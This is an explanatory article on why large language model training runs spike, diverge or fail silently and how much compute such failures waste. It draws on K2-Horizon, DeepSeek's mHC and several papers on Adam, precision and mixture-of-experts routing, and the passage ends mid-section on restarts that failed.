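# Training stability and the cost of frontier AI progress

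## What is training stability, and how could it make AI progress cheaper?

Training stability is how reliably a large AI model's training runs smoothly, without interruption, and produces the result its developers expected. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words of text on thousands of chips over weeks or months. Sometimes the model's error suddenly jumps, a chip fails and halts all the others, or training finishes on schedule but the model turns out worse than planned. Each such failure wastes computing time, and often months of work. Some engineers and commentators therefore think that steadier, more predictable training would make progress on the most capable, or frontier, models cheaper and faster. This view reached more people in January 2026, after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on stabilising a new model design.

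### How a large training run works

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly it did. For a text of n tokens,

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41 percent on the right token. A training run is one continuous effort to push this number down.

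At each step of a training run, the model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter slightly to lower the loss. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts all the parameters a little. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. A rate that is too low wastes computing, while a rate that is too high makes the parameters overshoot, and the loss can rise.

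*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives figures from a real training run. The team's largest model has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion of them on any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Pre-training, the long first stage that takes most of the computing, ran for 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens in total. The learning rate rose over the first 4,500 steps to a peak of 0.00014 and stayed there, apart from a brief second warm-up when the team changed the data.

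The team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the run could resume, about every 250 steps. A restart resumes from the latest checkpoint, while a rollback resumes from an earlier one and discards more work. In a severe loss spike near step 84,114, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 5.4, meaning the typical probability assigned to the correct token fell from about 40 percent to less than half a percent. The team rolled back to step 82,001, and the run passed through the same steps without trouble the second time.

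No single chip can hold such a model, so developers spread the model and each batch over thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), which must exchange results before any of them can begin the next step. Because this training is synchronous, one failed GPU or server sends all the others back to the last checkpoint, as Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain from experience at Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. The developer keeps paying during the interruption. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating such faults, notes that the reserved chips continue to accrue GPU-hours while the job waits for a diagnosis. Goodput is the share of a cluster's paid time that produces training progress the developer keeps.

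Developers make most decisions before any of this, using experiments on small models. To choose a batch size, the K2 Team trained three small models at two batch sizes and picked the best of nine learning rates for each combination. The smaller batch size lowered the final training loss by 3 to 5 percent. The improvement was smaller on text held back from training, and there was none for one of the three models. Based on these results, the team halved its planned batch size. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, gives this rule in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025): "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." The final training run is the run, or the few runs, that directly produce the released model. Research compute includes that training as well as experiments, data generation and unreleased models.

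### What "stability" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a training run is stable if its loss has few spikes and does not diverge. A run diverges when its loss rises and does not recover. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg et al., 2026) counts a run as diverged once its loss stays more than 0.5 above its previous best for at least 600 consecutive steps. By that rule, a run that spikes and quickly recovers is stable.

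Infrastructure engineers tend to use "stability" differently, to mean few interruptions. A loss curve can look perfect even if the cluster stops several times a day. *SCOUT* cites a cluster of roughly 10,000 GPUs that recorded between 100 and 230 critical failures a week.

One successful run is weak evidence that a training recipe is safe, because the same recipe can fail when repeated. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model four times on data containing 15 percent random noise, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters. Two runs diverged and two did not. The noise was artificial, however, and on clean data none of their 20 seeds diverged at any model size.

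Stability also includes predictability, meaning that the finished model matches the forecast. The K2 Team trained four models of very different sizes on the same 22 trillion tokens, divided each model's loss by its final value, and found that the four curves nearly coincided. The division forces the curves to meet at the end, so their agreement shows that they have similar shapes but is little evidence of how good each model ends up. Even so, engineers can check a large run against a known shape during training. Forecasts sometimes fail, however, and Hugging Face warns that promising results from small experiments do not always carry over to larger models.

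A training run can have some of these properties and lack others. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes two small biology models whose loss spiked several times during training. The loss recovered without intervention, and checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike scored about the same on held-out data. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes the opposite case, in which the outputs of a few sub-networks in the deeper layers grew explosively while the loss hardly changed. If such a fault goes uncorrected and harms the finished model, it is a silent failure, and watching for loss spikes would miss it.

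### Three arguments that stability saves money

DeepSeek published *mHC* on December 31, 2025. The title is short for manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which enrich the connections between a model's layers while using a mathematical constraint to keep the signals in them from growing out of control. The paper's technical conclusion is that the constraint allows stable training at scale, which the earlier, unconstrained hyper-connections did not. Within days, commentators added their own interpretations of what this meant economically.

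Gizmochina's *DeepSeek kicks off 2026 with new AI architecture* (2026) presented the method as a fix for training runs that fail midway, wasting weeks of work and thousands of GPU-hours. A day later, Constellation Research's *DeepSeek's paper latest evidence AI muscle head era coming to end* (2026) described it as another sign that AI would become far more efficient and might need less computing. In mid-January, The Star's *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (2026) described it as part of DeepSeek's effort to compete with richer American rivals by building cost-effective models. The payments news site PYMNTS gave the fullest account in *DeepSeek Takes a Shot at AI Cost Structure*, which attributed a significant share of rising training costs to instability, because developers extend runs, restart failed ones and add redundancy. It also acknowledged that DeepSeek had disclosed no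 specific savings.

Model developers also take training stability seriously and spend money on it. StepFun calls stability a "first-class requirement" in *Step 3.5 Flash*. It built a separate monitoring system for its 4,096 GPUs, which together send nearly six million measurements at every training step.

Three different arguments run through all this, and they need different evidence.

More stable training could make AI progress cheaper partly because developers would throw away less work. For runs with frequent checkpoints, Gizmochina exaggerates when it describes companies starting again from scratch. The longest rollback in pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model went back 4,217 steps, less than 1 percent of the run, although there were many shorter ones too. Some runs do start over, though. Hugging Face restarted a run for SmolLM3, a small model due to train on 11 trillion tokens,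 after the first trillion. Hardware failures also waste training time. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate at one every 18 minutes and the recovery time at up to 10 minutes, which could leave as little as 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44 percent.

Another argument is that stability makes cheaper but delicate designs usable, which would save money even if no training runs were being lost. If a new design reaches the same loss with less computing, an advantage known as a compute multiplier, but diverges at full size, the developer has to stay with a safer, more expensive one. DeepSeek's paper is an example. Hyper-connections had looked promising since 2024, as Techzine's *DeepSeek breakthrough gives LLMs the highways it has long needed* recounts, but models that used too many of them became unstable and stopped learning. DeepSeek trained models of 3, 9 and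 27 billion parameters with a constrained version. According to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek develops mHC AI architecture to boost model performance* (2026), these models beat their unconstrained counterparts across eight benchmarks, with a hardware overhead of 6.27 percent.

Much of the January commentary conflated these two arguments. The standard connections between layers are already safe, as Techzine points out, and DeepSeek fixed an instability that hyper-connections had introduced. Its result therefore affects which designs a developer can use, but has little effect on how often ordinary runs crash.

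StepFun faced the same tradeoff on a smaller scale. Its engineers wanted to use a faster-converging calculation inside their optimizer. It reduced loss modestly but consistently, but it also caused rare spikes from which the run could not recover. They traced the problem to rounding errors and switched that one calculation to a more precise number format, which stopped the spikes and preserved the reduction in loss.

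Better forecasts could also reduce the need for trial runs and safety margins. A developer who does not trust the forecast may add a run at intermediate size or set the learning rate lower than necessary. To keep training stable, for instance, the K2 Team held the learning rate at a tenth of its peak through the later stages, in which the model learns to handle longer documents. Developers who trusted the forecast could go from small experiments to the full run with fewer runs in between. They would save time as well as computing, and Hugging Face thinks time matters a great deal because a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. The savings from fewer trials and smaller margins are also the hardest to estimate, because training logs don't show which trials a developer would have skipped or what higher learning rate it would have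 used.

### The sceptical reply

A sceptic could argue that instability is a nuisance but adds little to the cost of progress. Let w be the share of a final training run's compute that is wasted, and f the share of research compute used for final training runs. Making those runs perfectly stable would then save at most w × f of all research compute. For illustration, if w were 5 percent and f were 20 percent, the saving would be at most 1 percent.

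There is evidence that w can be small. Salpekar and colleagues report effective training time of 95 to 97 percent on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, and StepFun saw a single transient spike over 17.2 trillion tokens. As for f, Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* points out that the $6 million training cost DeepSeek gave for V3 covered only the final training run, while experts put the true computing cost nearer half a billion dollars.

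The sceptic can also reply that if a design prone to instability turns out to be cheaper, the saving comes from the design, and a different, stable design might have delivered it too. As for trial runs, the sceptic can say that most small experiments are run to find out what works, so the K2 Team would have had to compare batch sizes and data mixtures even if the loss had never spiked.

Goodput records from the largest clusters would test the claim about waste most directly. Salpekar and colleagues estimate goodput of 44 percent at 100,000 GPUs, which suggests that losses grow steeply with scale. But their remedy, which lets the healthy parts of the cluster keep training while the failed part recovers, raises goodput to 80 percent, so a developer that already has such a system has much less left to gain.

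For delicate designs, the most useful comparison is between the stabilised design and the best design that never needed stabilising, at full size and with the overhead counted. A win over unconstrained hyper-connections at 27 billion parameters doesn't meet that standard. The case for smaller margins would be stronger if developers published forecasts before a large run and then met them, and stronger still if there were signs that they had cut their trial runs as a result. It would be weaker if developers forecast well but kept running just as many trials.

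Little of this evidence is public. The K2 Team notes in *K2-Horizon* that even developers who release their models rarely release the data, intermediate states and decisions behind them. The most detailed training logs come from groups that publish on principle. Far less is disclosed by the companies with the largest clusters, where a percentage point of waste costs the most.

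## Why do large training runs go wrong?

Many failures also appear in small models when the training settings are harsh enough, so researchers can study them without the largest companies' training logs. Some failures are obvious in the loss curve, but others make the finished model worse than it should be even though the curve looks normal.

### Steps that are too large

Gradient descent, the basic method of training, can fail with a single parameter. Suppose the loss is L(θ) = ½λθ², a bowl with its lowest point at θ = 0. The curvature λ measures how sharply the sides steepen. The slope at θ is λθ, so one step with learning rate η gives

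θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηλθₜ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ.

In a bowl-shaped loss, each gradient descent step multiplies the parameter's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. If ηλ is 0.5, the distance halves. If ηλ is 1.5, the step overshoots and lands on the other side of the bowl, but only half as far out, so the parameter still settles. Above ηλ = 2, the parameter moves farther away with every step. If ηλ is 2.1, each step lands 1.1 times as far out, so after 50 steps the distance has grown about 117-fold and the loss, which depends on its square, almost 14,000-fold.

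A large model's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and the sharpest curvature limits how high the learning rate can be. Training tends to approach that limit on its own. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which the curvature rose until it passed 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The loss then spiked, the parameters moved into a flatter region, and the curvature began to climb again. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

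A model can therefore be slightly past the limit without failing. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, and found curvatures 5 to 14 percent above 2/η in several directions. The curvature along the step the optimizer took was right at the limit, and the run didn't diverge. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a tiny network's loss kept falling after the steepest curvature passed the limit, and spiked only when the curvature along the gradient passed it too.

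### When Adam's estimate lags

Most developers train with Adam, or a close variant, instead of plain gradient descent. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Adam then moves the parameter by η·mₜ/(√vₜ + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (This omits a correction for the first few steps.) Dividing by √v gives larger steps to parameters whose gradients have been small, which usually speeds up training. The weak point is v, the second-moment estimate, which reacts slowly when the gradients change. With β₂ at its common default of 0.999, v reflects roughly the last thousand steps.

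Suppose a parameter's gradient has been about 0.001 for a long time and then jumps to 0.1. With β₂ = 0.999, √v rises only to about 0.0033. If we ignore the averaging in m, Adam takes a step about 30 times its usual size. With β₂ = 0.95, the step would be about 4.5 times as large as usual.

*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) tested this explanation on models that learn to match images with text. The researchers tracked the ratio of the current squared gradients to Adam's estimate of them. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after a jump in that ratio in the model's first layer. The probability of a spike following such a jump by chance was about 1 percent. The ratio in the other layers they checked did not predict spikes in this way. Spikes became more frequent with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates.

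Bai and colleagues showed that Adam can run into this problem without any sudden change in the data. In their test on the same one-parameter bowl, with a curvature of 1, Adam's loss spiked at learning rates far below 2, the limit under which plain gradient descent converges. As the parameter nears the bottom, its gradient shrinks, v shrinks with it, and the effective learning rate η/√v rises. Adam also averages the gradient, which raises the stability limit from 2 to 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), or 38 for the usual β₁ of 0.9. The loss spiked each time the effective rate reached about 38.

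In one of their runs, training crossed the limit at step 782 and the gradients began to grow. This should have raised v and shortened the steps, but old values dominated the average, so v kept shrinking until step 845. It then rose and ended the spike. With much faster averages (β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5), the loss only oscillated.

The mathematical proof covers only the one-parameter case, and the support at larger sizes is experimental. When the team trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens, lowering β₂ made spikes rarer. However, a lagging estimate is unlikely to explain every spike in current models. Many developers already set β₂ to 0.95 or lower, and the K2 Team used 0.95 for all its *K2-Horizon* models, including the largest, which still had severe spikes.

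### Attention scores that grow too large

Other failures start inside the model. A transformer's attention layers compute two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key, and score each pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other. The softmax function turns these scores, called attention logits, into weights that add up to 1 and determine how much each token draws on the others.

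Softmax is very sensitive to scale. Logits of 0 and 2 give weights of 12 and 88 percent, but logits of 0 and 20 give the second token practically all the weight. Small changes to the parameters then barely alter the result, so there is almost no gradient to learn from. Logits can also grow fast, because doubling both the queries and the keys quadruples them. Wortsman and colleagues suspect that this rapid growth causes the instability.

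Engineers first encountered the problem in very large models, including an image model with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it in small ones by raising the learning rate. They trained transformers of many sizes at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. At the high rates, the attention logits exploded and the loss diverged, even in models about a thousand times smaller than others in the study. Larger models failed at lower learning rates, which helps explain how a learning rate can be safe in every small experiment and still ruin the full-size run. Adding layers increased the models' sensitivity to the learning rate faster than widening the layers did.

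Every run whose largest attention logit had passed 10,000 had diverged. Extrapolating from smaller models, the researchers predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that level at a learning rate of 0.01, and when they trained it, it diverged. They also forced large logits on a network of 10 million parameters. Its loss got worse at around 1,000, and at 10,000 it did worse than a network with no attention layers. Large logits therefore cause harm directly and are not just a symptom of some other fault. However, the researchers mainly studied slow divergence, and they treat fast spikes as a separate problem.

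### Noise in the data

Engineers often suspect bad data when a run fails. Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested this by adding random tokens to clean text and training models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, with 20 random seeds for each setting. None of the models trained on clean text diverged.

Noise in the training data made many models diverge, and the kind of noise mattered. Random tokens drawn from a pool of only five did more harm than tokens drawn from the full vocabulary of 200,000, and inserting random tokens between real ones did more harm than overwriting real ones. Whether the five tokens were common or rare made almost no difference. None of the models with 540 million parameters diverged at 30 percent noise, but all 20 did at 70 percent. Deeper models diverged much more easily. One with 35 layers diverged in 15 percent of runs at only 5 percent noise. Making a ten-layer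 model four times wider had little effect.

The researchers also compared these runs with runs on clean text at excessive learning rates, and found that the largest attention logit at step 1,000 differed between the two kinds of failure. Runs with high learning rates began to diverge in settings where this logit exceeded about 4,000. (The threshold is lower than the 10,000 that Wortsman and colleagues reported, partly because Zhang's team measured earlier in training.) Runs on noisy data began to diverge at about 1,800 and never reached 4,000, even when every seed failed. An engineer whose run has diverged could use this difference to decide whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate.

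But random noise is probably not a leading cause of failure in current large runs. Real training data contains random strings, such as the codes that software uses to label files, but they make up far less than 30 percent of it. The models in the study also lacked a common safeguard that rescales queries and keys. With that safeguard added, no run diverged, even at 70 percent noise.

### Rounding errors that build up

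Transformers produce a second set of scores at the end, called output logits, with one for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts them into the model's predicted probabilities. These logits can drift far from zero, and *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) explains why that is dangerous.

The Adam optimizer makes the average logit drift. For each training example, the gradient pushes the correct token's logit up and all the others down, by amounts that sum to zero. But Adam divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, which differs greatly between common and rare tokens, so the updates no longer cancel. In exact arithmetic the drift would do no harm, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 200 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged.

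Most training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds numbers to about eight significant binary digits. Between 128 and 256 it can represent only whole numbers, so logits of 200.3 and 200.6 for two tokens become 200 and 201. The second token should be about 1.35 times as likely as the first, but rounding makes it 2.7 times as likely.

To test whether rounding links the drift to the failures, the team trained models of 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the compute-optimal amount for that size. They varied only the precision of the final layer. The runs with the lowest precision failed first, and those with the usual mix of formats failed later. All five runs with 32-bit numbers stayed stable even though their logits also grew, so the drift caused failures only when combined with the coarser rounding of lower precision.

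Chen and colleagues call these failures time-bomb spikes, because a run can look healthy for most of its length before its loss rises permanently. In another experiment, two models of 404 million parameters followed nearly the same loss curve for most of a 96-billion-token run, and then the one with the higher learning rate deteriorated and never recovered. This is the worst time for a developer's run to fail, because most of the computing has already been used. The settings were extreme, however. The 28-million-parameter runs used a peak learning rate of 0.1, about 125 times what the K2 Team used for its 0.9-billion-parameter model, and they had no weight decay, a routine shrinking of the parameters that delays this failure. Chen and colleagues say the results may not carry over to ordinary large runs.

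Lower-precision number formats make instability even more likely. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (Anand and Su, 2025) reports work at Harvard's Kempner Institute on microscaling formats, which store numbers in 8 bits or fewer and give each block of, say, 32 numbers a shared scale. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support these formats directly. The team trained nearly a thousand language models with different combinations of formats, and every combination eventually became unstable, especially in the larger models with longer training.

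One cause is the rule for choosing the scale. In the common 8-bit version, a block whose largest value is 0.99 gets a scale of 1/512. Dividing by that scale turns 0.99 into about 507 and 0.90 into about 461. The largest number the format can hold is 448, so both values are reduced to 448, which stands for 0.875, and the difference between them is lost. Most blocks contain a wide spread of values and lose little this way. But the weights in a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep signals at a steady size, cluster tightly around 1, so a whole block of them can become the same number.

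This clamping can't be the full explanation, because raising the shared scale by one notch, which should have relieved it, hardly improved stability. Keeping the normalisation weights out of the low-precision format delayed the failure but didn't always prevent it. The timing of the intervention mattered more. In a simplified model that reliably failed near step 5,100, switching everything to 32-bit numbers at step 4,500 prevented the failure, but switching at step 5,080 only postponed it. This suggests that by then the accumulated errors had already done lasting damage to the parameters.

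### Routers and outliers

Mixture-of-experts models have an extra weak point in the router, which assigns tokens to sub-networks called experts. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on one such model, describes a feedback loop in which an expert that receives more tokens gets more training and improves, so the router sends it still more tokens and the other experts fall further behind.

Changes in routing can also disrupt experts that were performing well. *Grouter* (2026) describes a method that largely decides in advance which tokens go to which experts. Training with this method produced no gradient spikes, whereas three standard routing methods produced frequent, large ones. The paper's proposed explanation is that a shifting router occasionally sends an expert tokens unlike those it has learned from, and the abnormal gradients overwrite what the expert had learned. The measurements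 fit this explanation, although a fixed assignment also changes other things about training.

Another problem is outliers, a few internal signals (activations) that become far larger than the rest. *Motif 3* notes that they grow more common as training goes on. The usual design of an expert makes them more likely because it multiplies two signals, so if both grow tenfold, their product grows a hundredfold. Normalisation layers limit the typical signal but not the largest one. As the K2 Team points out, a single normalised value can in theory reach the square root of the model's width, or about 90 for a width of 8,192, so wider models leave more room for extremes.

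Outliers and routing may reinforce each other. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that spikes in DeepSeek's trillion-parameter models consistently came with outliers in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make the outliers worse. An outlier changes the signal that the router receives in later layers, so tokens may go to different experts, whose unusual gradients can produce more outliers. DeepSeek's engineers improved stability by no longer synchronizing the router's updates with those of the rest of the model, and by capping the signals inside the experts. Since each change helped, both routing and outliers probably contributed to the instability.

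The Russian technology company Yandex trained a model with 80 billion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a preliminary run in which the experts' outputs grew rapidly and the loss spiked. Two changes to the router did not fix the problem, but a penalty on large expert outputs did. In this model, at least, activations could grow out of control with little contribution from the router. Zhang and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models at three sizes diverged on noisy data about as often as ordinary models, and that experts that received more of the noise did not produce larger outputs.

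### Failures that the loss curve hides

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes two main kinds of silent failure, broken causality and numerical bias, in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*. He draws on a conversation with someone he doesn't name, so the post is better evidence of what engineers worry about than of what happened in any particular run.

A language model has to predict each token from the earlier ones only, but some methods of routing tokens to experts break this rule by accident. In ordinary routing, each token goes to the experts with the highest scores for it, which can leave some experts overloaded and others idle. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead picks the tokens that score highest for it, which keeps the load even. If an expert may take two of four tokens, and the tokens score 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, it takes the second and the fourth.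 Without the fourth token, it would have taken the first and the second. Whether the expert processes the first token therefore depends on a token three places later.

During training, the model learns to rely on information from later tokens, which don't exist yet when the finished model writes text. Its tokens may then go to different experts than they would have in training. Dropping tokens causes the same problem, because if an overloaded expert skips the lowest-scoring tokens, a higher-scoring later token can push out an earlier one. Patel repeats rumours that tie the first fault to Llama 4 and the second to Gemini 2 Pro.

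He also admits that he doesn't fully understand why such a small deviation should matter so much. Part of the reason may be that a good model has little left to learn about each token. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to only about 1.3 bits of missing information per token. Each decision about whether an expert processes a token can leak up to one bit about later tokens, and a large model makes many such decisions for every token. The actual leak is probably far smaller, but even a small one could lower the training loss noticeably, which would look like an improvement to an engineer watching the curve.

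Numerical bias means errors that all point in the same direction. If each of n additions has an independent random error of typical size σ, the errors partly cancel and the total error grows like σ√n. If each addition has the same error b, the total error is nb. For 10,000 additions with errors of 0.001, the random errors add up to about 0.1 and the biased ones to 10.

Patel gives the example of a bug that he heard had slowed the original training of GPT-4. The software added up numbers from many GPUs in FP16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits. FP16 can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but only the even ones between 2,048 and 4,096. If a program starts at zero and repeatedly adds 1, the total is correct until it reaches 2,048. Adding 1 more gives 2,049, which is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back down to 2,048. The total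 therefore stops growing, and after 10,000 additions it is almost five times too small. Patel says the total stops at 1,024 and ends up ten times too small, but FP16 can represent 1,025 exactly, so the total would continue past 1,024.

Such a bug is hard to find because it depends on scale. Software that adds up contributions of 1 in sequence is exact for 2,000 of them but badly wrong for 10,000, so it could pass every test on a small cluster. Bias can also cause visible failures. In the microscaling experiments, rounding biased the gradients until the loss diverged. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar case in FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, where Qiu and Yao found that biased rounding errors corrupted the updates to the model's weights.

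Updates can also become too small. Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrink as models get larger and learning rates rise. In a model of 4.8 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3, they fell to about the size of ε, a constant, normally 0.00000001, that Adam adds to the denominator when it scales each update. At that size, ε noticeably shrinks the updates. The loss doesn't spike, but the model learns less than it could. When the researchers made ε ten million times smaller, the loss improved. StepFun had another problem that was easy to miss while training the model in *Step 3.5 Flash*. Some experts effectively died while the router's statistics still looked healthy.

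### What researchers still dispute

How much the data is to blame remains an open question. When Google engineers trained PaLM, a 2022 language model, they restarted from a different checkpoint and replayed the batches that had preceded a spike, and the spike did not return. Chen and colleagues found that skipping the offending batches only postponed the next spike. In their experiments, ignoring the 0.2 percent of tokens with the highest loss did suppress visible spikes, but the model learned more slowly. Zhang and colleagues made models diverge with noise alone, whereas Ru and colleagues, in an earlier study, drew noise from the whole vocabulary and found only modest increases in loss. These results are compatible if unusual data mostly sets off spikes in models whose parameters or optimizer state are already fragile. If so, removing bad batches would remove the trigger without making the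 model less fragile.

Researchers also disagree about the roles of the optimizer and the shape of the loss surface in causing spikes. Some think the surface curves more sharply as the loss falls, until steps of ordinary size overshoot. Bai and colleagues showed that Adam can produce spikes even when the curvature is constant, so increasing curvature isn't necessary. They accept that the two effects probably combine in large models, where nobody has yet separated them. It is also unclear whether every spike is harmful. The same team sorted spikes in transformers into neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic ones, but has no precise way to tell them apart.

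The most important dispute for the cost of frontier models is whether new kinds of failure keep appearing as training runs grow. If there are only a few kinds, developers can solve each one once and then train larger models with little risk. But Patel's contact said that numerical errors alone can arise in so many ways that new ones will keep appearing at each scale.

The experiments give some support to both views. Wortsman and colleagues showed that two failures from very large runs also occur in small models, and they predicted one of them before it happened, although they already knew what to look for. New failures still appear when developers change the size, length or arithmetic of their runs. Yandex saw no sign of its instability in smaller models, time-bomb spikes appear only after unusually long training, and each new number format seems to bring its own rounding problems.

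Failures in large training runs often become much cheaper to study once someone has seen them. Yandex reproduced its spike in a model with the full width but fewer layers, and could then test remedies at a fraction of the cost. Failures are expensive mainly when they first appear in the middle of a large run. The search for unknown failures has had at least one success. Wortsman and colleagues found the problem with ε before it had caused any run to fail, by tracking how gradients changed from one model size to the next.

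## How much computing is lost to spikes, rollbacks and hardware faults?

Google and ByteDance have reported losing 3 to 7 percent of the time on large training runs to interruptions, while Reflection, a newer American developer, lost about a sixth. The amount of computing lost because of loss spikes varies even more. StepFun saw one brief spike in a whole run, but the K2 Team discarded at least 17,000 steps, and possibly several times as many, while pre-training its largest model.

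### Early runs

In 2022, Google's engineers reported that the loss spiked roughly 20 times while they trained the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters. Each time, they went back about 100 steps and skipped a few hundred batches. The rewinds add up to about 2,000 steps, less than 1 percent of the run.

Meta had a harder time with OPT-175B, a model from the same year, and published its engineers' logbook. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman (2026), of Argonne National Laboratory, reports that the team restarted training by hand 35 times in two months on only about 1,000 GPUs, and cycled out more than 100 servers in that time. Foreman also lists BLOOM and GLM-130B, from the same period, as having repeated loss spikes, which grew worse in GLM-130B as training went on.

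The main problem for Llama 3 in 2024 was the size of the cluster. Meta trained the largest version on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, and the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. According to Foreman, 99 percent of the recoveries were automatic.

At the end of that year, DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 without any irrecoverable loss spikes or rollbacks. Its engineers later had to deal with repeated spikes when they trained V4.

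These numbers measure different things. A training run loses almost no time to a loss spike that fades while the engineers let training continue, but it loses time to a broken server even if the loss curve is perfect. DeepSeek's statement about V3 rules out rollbacks, but hardware faults could still have forced the job to restart many times.

### How the K2 Team counts spikes

Most developers judge spikes by eye. The K2 Team instead applied one definition to every step of its runs, first for the 70-billion-parameter model in *K2-V2* (2025) and then for all six models in *K2-Horizon*. It gives each step a score:

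z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here y is the loss at that step and m is the median loss over a recent window covering 1 percent of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between the loss and that median. The factor 1.4826 puts the score on roughly the same scale as standard deviations when the noise follows a bell curve. Medians are useful because a few enormous values barely change them, so an earlier spike doesn't hide a later one.

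The team flags a spike when z exceeds 5, and the episode lasts until z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. In one short spike, the flagship's loss rose from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07, a z of about 15. One unit of z was therefore about 0.012 in loss, so the detector would have flagged any loss above roughly 0.95.

When a run goes back to a checkpoint, it discards the training done since that checkpoint. The team included spikes from this discarded training in its count, but counted only rewinds of more than 250 steps as rollbacks.

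| Model | Steps | Spikes in the finished run | Spikes in discarded stretches | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
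| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

The flagship was by far the least stable, but size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The team rolled the 7B model back 43 times and the 32B model 13 times, although both trained on the same batches at every step and their loss curves had nearly the same shape. The 7B model's learning rate was twice as high, which may have contributed. Yet the 3.7B model had an even higher learning rate and needed only one rollback. It shared its data order with the 36B model, which was also stable, so data order may have mattered too. Four runs are too few to separate these explanations. The 36B model is a mixture-of-experts model, like the flagship, so models with that design can train stably.

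Most of the flagship's spikes were brief. In phase 1 of the finished run, half lasted four steps or fewer, although the median spike peaked at a z of about 17 and the largest at about 950. Spikes preceded 35 of the 40 rollbacks.

The flagship also kept spiking late in its run. About half of its spikes fell in the first 40 percent of training, compared with the vast majority of K2-V2's. The team suspects that the learning rate explains the difference. It fell steadily in K2-V2 but stayed at its peak in every K2-Horizon model except the smallest. The smallest model's rate also fell, and 91 percent of its spikes came early.

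The team found that the size of the gradient gave very little warning of a spike. Each standard deviation of increase nearly doubled the odds that a spike would begin, but only over the last ten steps beforehand, when the spike may already have been under way. Engineers therefore could not have used the increase to stop the run in time.

The team training K2-V2 let narrow loss spikes pass and rolled back only for wide ones, because it had seen wide spikes sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tasks. Its software counts a spike as wide if the loss stays above one threshold for a whole window of steps and passes a second, higher threshold at least once.

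### When restarting does not help

The flagship's worst stretch began near step 199,555 of phase 1, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again in nearly the same place. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps.

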